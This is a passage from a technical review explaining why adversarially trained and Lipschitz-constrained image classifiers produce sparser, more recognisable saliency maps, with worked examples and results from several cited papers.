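Etmann and colleagues attribute the weak link on ImageNet to the network's non-linearity. The linearised estimates seem adequate, since they correlated strongly with the distances that an attack found, even on ImageNet. The error terms weaken the link. In the least robust ImageNet network, the median size of x·(∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ) was only about 40 per cent of the winning logit's median lead over its closest rival, compared with almost 100 per cent in the most robust. (The paper's text assigns these figures to MNIST, but the graph's caption shows that they belong to ImageNet.) The researchers conjecture that the penalty made the ImageNet networks more linear, and so more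 like the classifier in the proof.

On MNIST, by contrast, the share stayed close to 100 per cent until the median linearised robustness reached about 2.4, then quickly fell below 50 per cent as the bias terms grew. The alignment score levelled off at about the same point. Greater distance from the boundary therefore did not guarantee greater resemblance, even on simple images.

Other researchers have reasoned in the opposite direction, taking clear maps as a sign of robustness. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) presents cleaner saliency maps as further support for a new training method. It cites Etmann and colleagues for the link between alignment and robustness, "at least in some synthetic settings". But a high alignment score alone is not evidence of robustness, because the score also depends on the zero point.

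### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number k for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k ‖x − y‖

for all pairs of inputs x and y. It is 5 for the function 5x and 1 for 0.01 sin(100x). The norm of the gradient can never exceed it. A gradient penalty acts only at the training images, whereas a limit on the Lipschitz constant applies to every possible input.

Serrurier, Béthune and colleagues, in *Building explainable and robust neural networks by using Lipschitz constraints*, note that a network's Lipschitz constant is very hard to calculate exactly. But multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper limit, so a network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer is. One way to ensure this is to divide each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. A layer that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5 would then stretch them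 by 1 and 0.17. Over many layers, the second direction would almost vanish, and the gradient with it. Serrurier and colleagues therefore adjust the weights further to bring all the factors close to 1. They also replace ReLU, which loses information by setting negative values to zero, with an activation function that sorts pairs of values. They leave out batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values during training, because its constant has no upper limit.

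The constraint gives a guarantee for each image. If a two-class 1-Lipschitz classifier outputs 0.8, no change to the image with a Euclidean norm below 0.8 can make the output negative and flip the decision.

But the Lipschitz constraint alone cannot make a saliency map recognisable. Dividing the output of any two-class network with a Lipschitz constant of 50 by 50 gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same decisions and has the same saliency map after rescaling. Its outputs may be so close to zero that the guarantee is nearly useless. The training loss has to push the outputs away from zero while the constraint limits the slope.

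### Training with an optimal transport loss

Serrurier and colleagues use a loss that does this. For two classes with labels y = −1 and y = +1, it is

(average of f over class −1) − (average of f over class +1) + λ × average of max(0, m − y f(x))

The first two terms reward the network for moving the classes' average outputs apart. The last term penalises images that are on the wrong side of the boundary or whose outputs are within a margin m of zero.

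The first two terms come from optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another with the shortest average movement. Suppose each image is a single number, with 5 and 7 in the positive class and 1 and 2 in the negative class. Moving 5 and 7 onto 1 and 2 takes an average distance of 4.5. The function f(x) = x − 3.5 separates the average outputs of the two classes by the same 4.5. No 1-Lipschitz function can separate them further, because two outputs can't differ by more than the distance between their inputs. At x = 5, the function gives 1.5, which is the distance to the boundary at 3.5. Moving against the gradient from 5 leads across the boundary to the other class.

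Serrurier and colleagues prove that this holds for images with many pixels if the network minimises the loss perfectly. The gradient then has a norm of 1 almost everywhere and lies along the line between an image and its partner in the other class under the transport plan. If the classes are separable and the margin is small enough, x − f(x)∇f(x) is also the point on the decision boundary nearest to x. An attack that follows the gradient therefore moves the image towards an example of the other class. Serrurier and colleagues regard the result as a counterfactual explanation, a changed image that shows what would have led to a different decision.

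On this account, the gradient should resemble the difference between two images, whereas Etmann and colleagues expected it to resemble the input. If one image shows a bareheaded person and its partner shows someone wearing a dark hat, the gradient should mark a patch above the face. Such a map could be easy to understand and still have a low alignment score.

However, the result does not guarantee a realistic image. Optimal transport pairs photographs by pixel distance, and a point halfway between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog looks like the two photographs overlaid. The proof also assumes an exact minimum, which training only approximates.

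On photographs of faces, following the gradient added or removed hats and moustaches and opened or closed mouths. The gradients for hats suggested that the network detected them mainly from a large dark area on top of the head. For moustaches, the researchers moved 5 to 20 times as far as f(x)∇f(x), the step that should in theory reach the boundary, so the smallest change that alters the decision may be much less visible than the changes in the printed examples. They report that following the gradient did not produce meaningful counterfactuals on ImageNet.

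### Saliency maps of 1-Lipschitz networks

*When adversarial attacks become interpretable counterfactual explanations*, an early version of a paper from 2022 by Serrurier and colleagues, compares these networks with ordinary ones on Fashion MNIST and on faces, using the moustache output for the faces. The table gives correlations for plain gradient maps, where higher is better. For the last row, the researchers replaced parts of each image with random values and compared the fall in the output with the total map score of those parts.

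| Correlation | Faces, 1-Lipschitz | Faces, ordinary | Clothing, 1-Lipschitz | Clothing, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map with SmoothGrad map | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Map with maps of slightly altered images | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Map scores with fall in output | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The researchers call plain gradients and SmoothGrad equivalent for 1-Lipschitz networks. This is fair for faces, but less so for clothing. The correlations with the fall in output are better than the ordinary networks', but still low. The plain gradient was not always the best method for 1-Lipschitz networks. When the researchers replaced parts of the clothing images with black instead of random values, the plain gradient's correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.54 for integrated gradients.

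The 1-Lipschitz network had no clear advantage over an adversarially trained one in a test where the uninformative part of each image was known. Each image contained a handwritten digit and a block with no information about the class, in random order. In the ordinary network's maps, 47.5 per cent of the top-ranked fifth of pixels fell in the uninformative block. The figure was 16.7 per cent for the adversarially trained network and 16.8 per cent for the 1-Lipschitz one.

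The two approaches differed much more in their agreement with the human importance maps from ClickMe. The table shows the scores for saliency maps on ImageNet.

| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 0.33 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 0.33 |
| ResNet50, harmonized with human maps | 0.44 |
| 1-Lipschitz, optimal transport loss | 0.54 |
| The same, with wider layers | 0.57 |

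The two ResNet50s have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one agreed with people no better than the ordinary one. This is at odds with the high agreement that Linsley and colleagues found for an adversarially trained ResNet50 in 2025. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the adversarially trained one was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one, which suggests that its adversarial training was mild. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the 1-Lipschitz network's higher agreement with people to robustness in general.

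### The loss and the constraint

None of these comparisons includes a 1-Lipschitz network trained with cross-entropy, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from the loss and how much from the constraint. Training with the optimal transport loss but without the constraint would not work, because a network that separates the classes could lower this loss indefinitely by scaling up its output.

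Some evidence suggests that this particular loss is not essential. Etmann and colleagues mention that Anil, Lucas and Grosse noticed interpretable saliency maps in Lipschitz-constrained networks in 2018, before Serrurier and colleagues published their loss. But that visual observation does not show that such maps would agree equally well with people's.

The choice of loss changes what a constrained network learns. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, dispute the common view that Lipschitz-constrained networks are less accurate, and find that the settings of the loss are crucial to the balance between accuracy and robustness. On Fashion MNIST, Serrurier and colleagues raised a 1-Lipschitz network's accuracy from 72.2 to 88.6 per cent by changing how the loss weights the wrong classes, but this made the network somewhat less robust. They did not compare the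 saliency maps before and after this change. That comparison, along with training the same constrained network with cross-entropy at several settings, would show how much the maps depend on the loss.

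## Why some robust models give sparse maps

A 1-Lipschitz network limits how much its output can change for an input change of a given Euclidean length, whereas much adversarial training uses input changes that are limited separately at each pixel. To a first approximation, the Euclidean limit penalises the Euclidean norm of the gradient, and the per-pixel limit penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The sum penalty favours sparse maps, but it can produce them by making the network insensitive to an informative part of the object.

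### Two features and two norms

Suppose a linear model recognises birds from two inputs, one measuring the beak and the other the wing. For a typical bird, the beak input is 1 and the wing input is 0.8, so the wing carries 0.8 of the beak's signal. The output must reach 1, which requires

w₁ + 0.8 w₂ = 1

The weights with the smallest sum of absolute values are (1, 0). Lowering the wing's weight by 0.1 reduces the output by 0.08, and raising the beak's weight by 0.08 restores it. Each swap lowers the sum by 0.02, so the sum keeps falling until the wing's weight is zero. The weights with the smallest Euclidean norm are about (0.61, 0.49), because one large weight, when squared, adds more to the norm than two moderate ones.

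If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, a linear model with weights (1, 0) is more robust than one with weights (0.61, 0.49), because its output can shift by at most 0.100 rather than 0.110. If the whole change is instead limited to a Euclidean length of 0.1, the second model is more robust, because its output can shift by at most 0.078, compared with 0.100 for the first.

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so the first model's map marks only the beak. This map is faithful, since the model does ignore the wing. But it would be wrong to conclude from it that wings don't help to identify birds. The map would mark only the beak even if the wing carried 0.99 of the beak's signal. Ignoring the wing also makes the first model's output 28 per cent noisier than the second's if both inputs contain independent noise of equal strength. Features dropped in this way may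 be one reason people have described adversarially trained networks' maps as incomplete.

For linear regression, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that adversarial training leads to exactly these solutions. If a model has more features than training examples, and the examples are linearly independent, then training with any budget up to a certain threshold gives the weights with the smallest dual norm among those that fit the data perfectly. With the bird as the only training example, the threshold is 1 for the per-input limit and 1.28 for the Euclidean limit. Above the threshold, the attacker can erase the whole signal and the best weights are all zero.

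Ribeiro and colleagues also trained models on ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients. The per-input limit gave sparse weights, almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso, a standard method that penalises the sum of absolute weights. The Euclidean limit gave results similar to ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights and rarely sets any to zero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) had already reported the sparsity under the per-input limit.

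### Features weaker than the budget

A classifier's output usually has no fixed target, so a different argument applies. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses one-layer networks such as logistic regression. It defines a feature's strength as half the difference between its averages in the two classes. If a pixel value averages 0.53 in one class and 0.47 in the other, its strength is 0.03.

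They then calculated how a step of adversarial training changes the weights on average. For a feature that is independent of the others within each class, and whose weight has the right sign, the weight moves away from zero by at most

c (a − ε)

where a is the feature's strength, ε is the per-pixel budget, and c is a factor that is never negative. With a budget of 0.1, the pixel in the example has a − ε = −0.07, so its weight shrinks. Ordinary training has no such threshold and can give many weak features substantial weights.

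If a feature is stronger than the budget, however, the average step increases its weight when that weight is close to zero. Strong features therefore do not vanish in this setting, unlike the wing in the regression model. The wing's strength of 0.8 would be well above a budget of 0.1, but the regression model dropped it because the output only had to reach 1 and the beak was enough. The features missing from a sparse map can therefore depend on the training loss as well as the norm. The theorem describes only the average direction of a single step, not the final weights.

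Sparse weights make integrated gradients sparse, at least in one-layer networks. Chalasani and colleagues show that each feature's attribution is proportional to its weight times its difference from the baseline. With a baseline of zero and weights of (1, 0), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the beak. With weights of (0.61, 0.49), it attributes 0.61 to the beak and 0.39 to the wing.

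For the same networks, they prove that per-pixel adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the integrated gradients of the loss between an image and nearby images. They interpret this as training for stable explanations. But a one-layer network's gradient has the same direction for every image, so its plain saliency map is perfectly stable after rescaling, no matter how the network was trained.

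### Sparsity gains in trained networks

To test whether the effect extends to deep networks, Chalasani and colleagues trained convolutional networks on three image datasets, as well as logistic regression models on two tabular datasets, one of mushrooms and one of e-mails. They compared adversarial training with an L1 weight penalty, which adds the absolute values of the model's weights to the loss. The table gives the gain in the Gini index of the integrated gradients and the loss of accuracy in percentage points, both relative to an ordinary model.

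| Data | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy loss, adversarial | Gini gain, weight penalty | Accuracy loss, weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushrooms | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| E-mails | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Adversarial training and the weight penalty perform similarly on the tabular datasets, where the model's weights determine its gradient directly. In a deep network, the gradient combines the weights of many layers, and it can be dense even if many individual weights are small. Adversarial training acts on the gradient itself, which may be why it made the deep networks' attributions much sparser than the weight penalty did. It also gave the better balance of accuracy and sparsity when the researchers varied the strength of both methods.

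Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on Fashion MNIST, which is considerable, although Chalasani and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small or absent. The CIFAR-10 result is more favourable. With a budget of only one level out of 255, the maps became sparser and accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

### Choosing a penalty for the map

If the limit on the attack determines the penalty on the gradient, researchers can choose the penalty first and then design an attack to match. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, do this by replacing the fixed budget with a cost h(δ) for each change δ. The attacker maximises the loss minus this cost. To a first approximation, training then adds the following penalty to the ordinary loss:

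h*(g) = max over δ of [ g·δ − h(δ) ]

Here g is the loss gradient, and h* is the Fenchel conjugate of h. For one pixel, suppose the attacker chooses a change δ to maximize the increase in loss minus δ²/(4ε). The best change is δ = 2εg, which raises the loss by 2εg². Subtracting δ²/(4ε) = εg² leaves εg², a penalty on the squared gradient like Ross and Doshi-Velez's. If nothing is subtracted for changes up to ε and larger ones are forbidden, the penalty is ε|g|, as in ordinary per-pixel adversarial training.

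To get connected maps, Gong and colleagues divide the image into patches, take the Euclidean norm of the gradient in each patch, and penalise the sum of these norms. Suppose an image has four pixels, with the first two in one patch and the last two in another. The gradients (3, 4, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 4, 0) have the same sum of absolute values, 7, but the patch penalty is 5 for the first and 7 for the second. The penalty therefore favours gradients whose large values fall in the same patch. The matching attack can change each patch by a limited Euclidean length.

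A third penalty, the elastic net, adds the sum of squares to the sum of absolute values, which is meant to make the choice of pixels more stable. If the wing's signal in the bird example rises from 0.99 to 1.01 times the beak's, minimizing the sum of absolute weights switches from using only the beak to using only the wing. The elastic net with equal parts of both terms gives each feature a weight of about 0.5 before and after this change. It also keeps the wing in the original example, with weights of about 0.66 for the beak and 0.43 for the wing. It would drop the wing there only if the squared term's coefficient were at most an eighth of the absolute term's.

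Gong and colleagues tested these penalties on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, using EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. The table shows some of their results. DiffROAR is measured by retraining networks on images with pixels removed. It is higher if the map's highest-ranked pixels are more useful for classification than its lowest-ranked ones. The number after each penalty is its strength.

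| Penalty | Gini index (%) | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.53 | 1.81 | 89.04 |
| Absolute values, 0.01 | 56.73 | 2.95 | 90.46 |
| Absolute values, 0.05 | 62.04 | 2.12 | 84.13 |
| Absolute values, 0.10 | 65.53 | 1.97 | 78.85 |
| Patches, 0.10 | 50.07 | 2.57 | 86.83 |
| Patches, 1.00 | 52.70 | 0.40 | 83.80 |
| Elastic net, 0.01 and 0.05 | 57.35 | 3.24 | 87.67 |

A map of random Gaussian values has a Gini index of about 41 per cent, so the ordinary network's map is only slightly sparser than noise. The weakest penalty on absolute values made maps clearly sparser without reducing accuracy. Stronger versions raised the Gini index further, but accuracy fell by more than ten points and DiffROAR fell back almost to the ordinary network's value. Beyond a certain point, greater sparsity did not make the marked pixels more informative. Gong and colleagues show example maps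 for the patch penalty but do not measure how connected the maps are.

They also used artificial images in which they knew the role of every region. Some parts of each object distinguished its class, while others mainly indicated where it was. When they counted only the distinguishing parts as correct, the absolute-value penalty raised recall, the share of those parts that the map marked, from 44.47 to 65.06 per cent. When they counted both kinds, recall fell from 9.86 to 6.41 per cent. Gong and colleagues attribute this drop to the less important regions fading from the map. These sparse maps therefore marked more of the distinguishing parts but less of the object as a whole.

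Gong and colleagues argue that their approach is more faithful than cleaning up a map afterwards. In their example, removing low values from an ordinary map raised its Gini index from 41.64 to 71.53 per cent but cut its fidelity score to 17.16 per cent of the original. Adversarial training with the elastic net gave a Gini index of 69.99 per cent and a fidelity of 100 per cent. However, this fidelity score is 100 per cent by definition, because it compares the map with the network's plain gradient, and here the map is that gradient. The score therefore does not show that the new network uses the same features as the old one.

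When the researchers added the penalties directly to the loss instead of using an attack, the example maps stayed noisy. The kinks that cause problems in ReLU networks probably don't explain this, because EfficientNet normally uses smooth activation functions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later obtained clean maps with a direct penalty, which suggests that other training choices were responsible for the noise. In a comparison in the paper's supplement, Gong and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise gave cleaner maps than ordinary training but much noisier ones than adversarial training.

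The same method can train maps to resemble human attention. Gong and colleagues used records of where experts had looked in photographs of birds, and penalised the gradient more strongly elsewhere. Because the penalty alone could only shrink derivatives, they also reversed the attack at the pixels the experts had looked at most. At the highest strength, the overlap between the top 5 per cent of pixels in the network's maps and in the experts' rose from 33.42 to 50.62 per cent, while accuracy fell from 67.58 to 64.99 per cent. With an unweighted Euclidean penalty, the overlap stayed between 31.83 and 34.22 per cent at every strength, so smoothing the network did not by itself move the maps towards the places where experts looked.

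### A theorem for two-layer networks

The first-order argument ignores curvature, and the exact results above apply only to linear or one-layer models. In October 2026, Lunk and colleagues published a theorem for nonlinear networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Training minimises

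average loss + ε TV + λ R

R is the weight decay term, half the sum of the squared weights. TV, the total variation term, measures how far an attacker can move the output in the wrong direction, which is up for an image labelled 0 and down for an image labelled 1. It is the largest such change within the budget ε, divided by ε and averaged over all the training images.

This objective is closely related to adversarial training. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the output and the label, and the network outputs 0.2 for an image labelled 0. If an attacker can raise the output to 0.5, the adversarial loss is 0.5. This objective is also 0.5, because the ordinary loss is 0.2 and the total variation term adds 0.3. With other losses, including cross-entropy, the two objectives generally differ.

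The theorem describes what happens as the number of training images n and the number of hidden units m grow to infinity while ε and λ shrink to zero. The budget must shrink slowly enough that

log(n)^1.5 / (ε√n) + 1 / (ε√m) → 0

and the ratio λ/ε must approach a positive, finite number α. One permitted choice is m = n and λ = ε = n^(−1/3), which gives α = 1. Under these conditions, some sequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest value of

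average of ‖∇f‖₁ + α × complexity of f

For a per-pixel limit, the first term is the average sum of the absolute derivatives. The second, called the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a two-layer network of any width can represent the function f. The proof must show that no sequence of networks can get below this value in the limit and that some networks come arbitrarily close to it. A further step shows that the weights stay bounded.

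Lunk and colleagues illustrate the result with points in a square. In the middle of the square, both labels are equally likely, so no decision boundary there is more accurate than any other. Ordinary training produced an irregular boundary that followed individual training points. Training with the total variation term or with per-input attacks produced boundaries that ran largely parallel to the axes, where the gradient depends on only one of the two coordinates. Euclidean attacks produced boundaries that were simpler than the ordinary one but roughly diagonal, so the gradient depended on both coordinates.

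The theorem assumes that each class has a continuous density and that the sum of the two densities is positive throughout the region of possible inputs. This is a strong assumption, because photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Under this assumption, only one function can minimize the expected loss with cross-entropy, so the choice of norm cannot affect the limit. With the absolute difference as the loss, the minimizing functions can differ only where both labels are equally likely, as in the middle of the square. At the nonzero budgets used in practice, the penalty can also change the network because training balances it against the loss, but the theorem does not cover that case.

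Even when several classifiers are equally accurate, the complexity term can prevent sparsity. Lunk and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, the quantity to minimise is the sum of the absolute weights plus α times their Euclidean norm. In the bird example, this gives weights of (1, 0) only if α is at most 0.25. With α = 1, as permitted above, the weights are about (0.69, 0.39), so the wing stays in the map. Lunk and colleagues used much smaller ratios, of 0.01 or less, in their experiments with two-layer networks.

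The theorem does not cover deep networks, although the researchers expect it could extend to networks with shortcut connections between layers. They also expect, but have not proved, a similar result for standard adversarial training, with the gradient of the loss in place of the gradient of the output.

### Hoyer sparsity under different attacks

To test the prediction, Lunk and colleagues needed a measure of sparsity that doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. The share of derivatives below a fixed threshold is unsuitable on its own, because shrinking all the derivatives raises it. They therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which for a gradient g with d entries is

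(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

The sparsity measure is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same size. In the bird example, it is 1 for the weights (1, 0) and 0.02 for (0.61, 0.49).

The first experiment used two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units, trained to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Their gradients had a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, compared with 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total variation term. The increase agrees with the theory, but the adversarially trained networks' gradients were still no sparser than random Gaussian values, which would have a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21 for images of this size.

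To test deep networks, the researchers trained ResNet18s on all ten CIFAR-10 classes with different per-pixel budgets, using five random seeds for each. As the budget increased, the sum of absolute derivatives fell and Hoyer sparsity rose, with very little variation between seeds. Even small budgets that barely affected accuracy on normal images had this effect. The researchers saw the same trends in ResNet50s that others had trained on ImageNet. They looked most closely at one adversarially trained ResNet50, in which most derivatives were extremely small but very few were exactly zero.

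These tests do not reproduce the conditions of the theorem. Weight decay stayed fixed as the budget changed, whereas in the theorem the two shrink together. The theorem is also about the limit as the budget goes to zero, and it does not imply that larger budgets make maps sparser.

When Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 against Euclidean attacks, the networks' robustness and the sum of absolute derivatives changed, but Hoyer sparsity did not rise, and even fell slightly as the attack budget grew. Increasing weight decay without adversarial training also had hardly any effect on sparsity. Robustness alone therefore doesn't explain sparse maps, and the choice of a per-pixel limit on the attack is part of the explanation.

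The paper's conclusion presents the theorem as an explanation for maps that are both sparser and more perceptually aligned. But the penalty itself does not favour recognisable features, because the sum of absolute derivatives, like the Gini index, does not depend on where the large values lie. A cleaner map also does not have to show evidence for the class in question. When Lunk and colleagues computed maps of a hummingbird photograph for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball", the adversarially trained networks' maps were again sparser and more structured than the ordinary network's.

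Gradients can also be recognisable without a per-pixel limit on perturbations. Kaur and colleagues found visible class features with randomized smoothing, which guarantees robustness to perturbations of limited Euclidean size. Ganz and Elad made CLIP's gradients recognisable by training with a Euclidean limit. A preference for sparse gradients cannot explain these results.

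## Whether insensitivity to unnatural changes explains the effect

A rival explanation for recognisable gradients is that the direction of the smoothing matters more than its amount. Most changes to a photograph's pixels produce an image that no camera would record, such as the same scene covered in coloured grain. On this account, ordinary networks have noisy gradients because they respond to these unnatural changes, and smoother training makes the maps recognisable by removing mainly these responses.

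### A useful input and a useless one

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Natural images occupy a tiny part of this space. Researchers picture that part as a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the image manifold. At any image on the manifold, some directions run along the surface, such as the change in pixel values when a cat turns its head or the light fades. These directions form the tangent space at that image. Directions at right angles to the tangent space lead off the manifold.

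The simplest example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 in all the data, so the manifold is the line x₂ = 0. A model that outputs x₁ + c·x₂ makes the same predictions on the data for every c, but its gradient is (1, c). With c = 10, 10/11 of the map's total score falls on x₂, which never affects a prediction on real data. The useless input also makes the model easy to attack. If the sign of the output decides the class, the point (1, 0) is 1 away from the decision boundary when c = 0, but about 0.1 away when c = 10.

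Ordinary training cannot correct this, because the error on the data does not depend on c. If c happens to start at 10, it stays there. Now let the model be w·x₁ + c·x₂, with x₁ as its target and an average x₁² of 1. With a gradient penalty, training minimises

(w − 1)² + λ(w² + c²)

The minimum is at c = 0 and w = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.01, w is 0.99, so the model loses almost no accuracy. With λ = 1, w falls to 0.5 and every prediction is half as large as it should be. The penalty applies equally to both weights, but only shrinking w raises the error. But a weak penalty shrinks c more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent needs about 2,300 steps to reduce c from 10 to 0.1 if λ is 0.01, and 21 steps if λ is 1.

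*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) generalizes this example by showing that, for any classifier, there are others that agree with it everywhere on the data manifold but have different gradients perpendicular to the manifold. The paper proposes projecting each map onto the manifold's tangent space, which in the example gives (1, 0) for every c. Like SmoothGrad, this cleans the map but leaves the network as easy to attack as before.

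### Measuring distance from the manifold

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested whether adversarial training has this effect on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The manifold of natural images has no known formula, so they approximated it with a VAE-GAN, a generative network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (128 for CIFAR-10) and rebuilds it from the list. The network rebuilds natural images fairly well but cannot reproduce arbitrary grain, so they used the Euclidean distance between an image and its rebuilt version as the image's distance from the manifold.

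Kim and colleagues altered test images with a 40-step attack, using a Euclidean budget equivalent to about 28 of 255 levels per pixel value on CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, the images that misled adversarially trained networks were closer to the manifold than those that misled ordinary ones. Larger training budgets brought them closer still. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training restricts gradients to the manifold, but altered images are only indirect evidence about a single gradient. Compression also tends to preserve blurred patterns better than fine grain, so smooth but unnatural changes may seem closer to the manifold than they are.

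*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) measures the fraction of the gradient itself that lies in the tangent space. In one comparison, it was 0.68 for a robust network and 0.31 for an ordinary one. In a network learning to classify digits, the fraction started at chance level, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fit the labels more closely. Training therefore adds some of the noise in an ordinary network's map, whereas in the two-input example the noise is all left over from the random starting weights.

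Kim and colleagues offer a geometric explanation based on earlier work on "boundary tilting". An ordinary network's decision boundary leans along directions in which the data hardly vary. The boundary can then pass very close to the data without causing errors, and the shortest path from a data point across it leads off the manifold. They conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. They saw this happen in small networks that separated two groups of points in a plane, where stronger attacks during training removed more of the tilt.

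They also tested whether the maps became more informative. They ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by a network's gradient, replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of them with a constant value, and trained new networks on the altered images. If the ranking is good, removing the top pixels should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones, and removing the bottom pixels should reduce it less. Results on both tests generally improved with stronger adversarial training, except for the plain gradient of networks trained against Euclidean attacks in the test that removed the bottom pixels.

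Stronger adversarial training also made the networks less accurate on normal images. With the same exception, the more accurate a network was, the less informative its map, which Kim and colleagues describe as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But accuracy and interpretability both depend on the training budget, so their correlation does not prove that a better map requires lower accuracy. In the two-input example, the map becomes perfect before accuracy drops noticeably. A method that reduced only off-manifold sensitivity might avoid the trade-off.

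### The gradient of an ideal classifier

Srinivas and colleagues turned the manifold account into a mathematical argument. They split the gradient g at an image into a part along the manifold, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. The gradient is well aligned with the manifold if ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖² is small. They define off-manifold robustness by comparing the average squared change in output caused by the off-manifold part of added noise with the change caused by all of the noise.

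For very small Gaussian noise, they prove that these two ratios are equal. A small noise vector u changes the output by g·u. If each entry of u has variance σ², the average square of this change is σ²‖g‖². The off-manifold part of the noise alone gives σ²‖g_off‖², so σ² cancels and the ratio is ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖². In the two-input example, this is 100/101 for c = 10 and 0 for c = 0. For larger noise, the result also depends on how strongly the manifold curves.

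This theorem is close to a restatement, since the gradient is what determines the response to small noise. It does not explain why robust networks have this property or why people recognise their gradients. For that, Srinivas and colleagues turn to the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that knows how probable every image is within each class. The gradient of its log-probability for class y is

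∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇ log p(x|j)

Each gradient on the right is the change that would make the image more typical of one class. Srinivas and colleagues argue that these changes lie along the manifold, so their weighted sum does too.

The subtraction also removes the background from the gradient. Suppose a classifier distinguishes birds from planes and gives an image a 60 per cent probability of showing a bird. Brightening a pixel in the sky might raise the image's log-probability by 0.7 per unit under both classes, so the bird gradient is 0.7 − (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0. At a pixel on the beak, the values might be 2 for birds and −1 for planes, so the bird gradient is 2 − (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1)) = 1.2. Srinivas and colleagues call the parts of an image that carry information about its class the signal and the rest the distractor, and the ideal classifier's gradient is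 zero on the distractor.

The argument assumes that all classes share one manifold. If instead all cats lay on the line x₂ = 0 and all dogs on the line x₂ = 1, the ideal classifier would use only x₂, and its gradient would be at right angles to both lines. The argument also assumes slightly noisy data, because the classifier is otherwise undefined away from the manifold. The researchers acknowledge that some datasets have no distractor, such as handwritten digits on black, or a collection that mixes everyday photographs with pictures of deep space, where even the background helps identify the class. An ideal classifier's gradient could then cover the whole image.

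Srinivas and colleagues connect the ideal classifier with robust networks using the same reasoning as in the two-input example. The squared gradient penalty is the sum of ‖g_on‖² and ‖g_off‖², and only the first term competes with the classification loss. The result is exact for linear models with a squared weight penalty, because the best weights are a weighted sum of the training images. If the images lie in a flat subspace, the weights do too. For deep networks, the researchers say they have no rigorous explanation and rely on experiments.

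### Noise on and off the manifold

For these experiments, they trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, Gaussian noise, Euclidean adversarial training or a smoothness penalty, which discourages changes in the output under noise. They varied the strength of each method. They then used an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images, to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. Finally, they added random noise of a fixed size, either within this space or at right angles to it, and measured how much the network's output changed.

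With little or no regularisation, the networks responded more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As regularisation increased, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed about the same. With even stronger regularisation, the on-manifold response fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply with it. All the methods showed a similar pattern, which matches the two-input example, where c disappears first and w shrinks later.

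A network can pass this test with a gradient that lies mostly off the manifold. Of the 3,072 directions in the space, 2,944 are off-manifold, so random off-manifold noise spreads over 23 times as many directions as on-manifold noise of the same size. If a network responds equally to both, about 96 per cent of its gradient's squared norm is off the manifold, the same share as for a random direction. For half of it to lie along the manifold, the network would have to respond almost five times as strongly to on-manifold noise as to off-manifold noise. The experiment therefore shows that robust training changes the gradient in the predicted direction, but a lower response to off-manifold noise is not enough to show close alignment with the manifold.

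Srinivas and colleagues also tested the distinction between signal and distractor using images of a handwritten digit with the letter A above or below it. They added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. However, the letter was the same in every image, which makes it easier to ignore than the background of a photograph.

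### Excessive robustness

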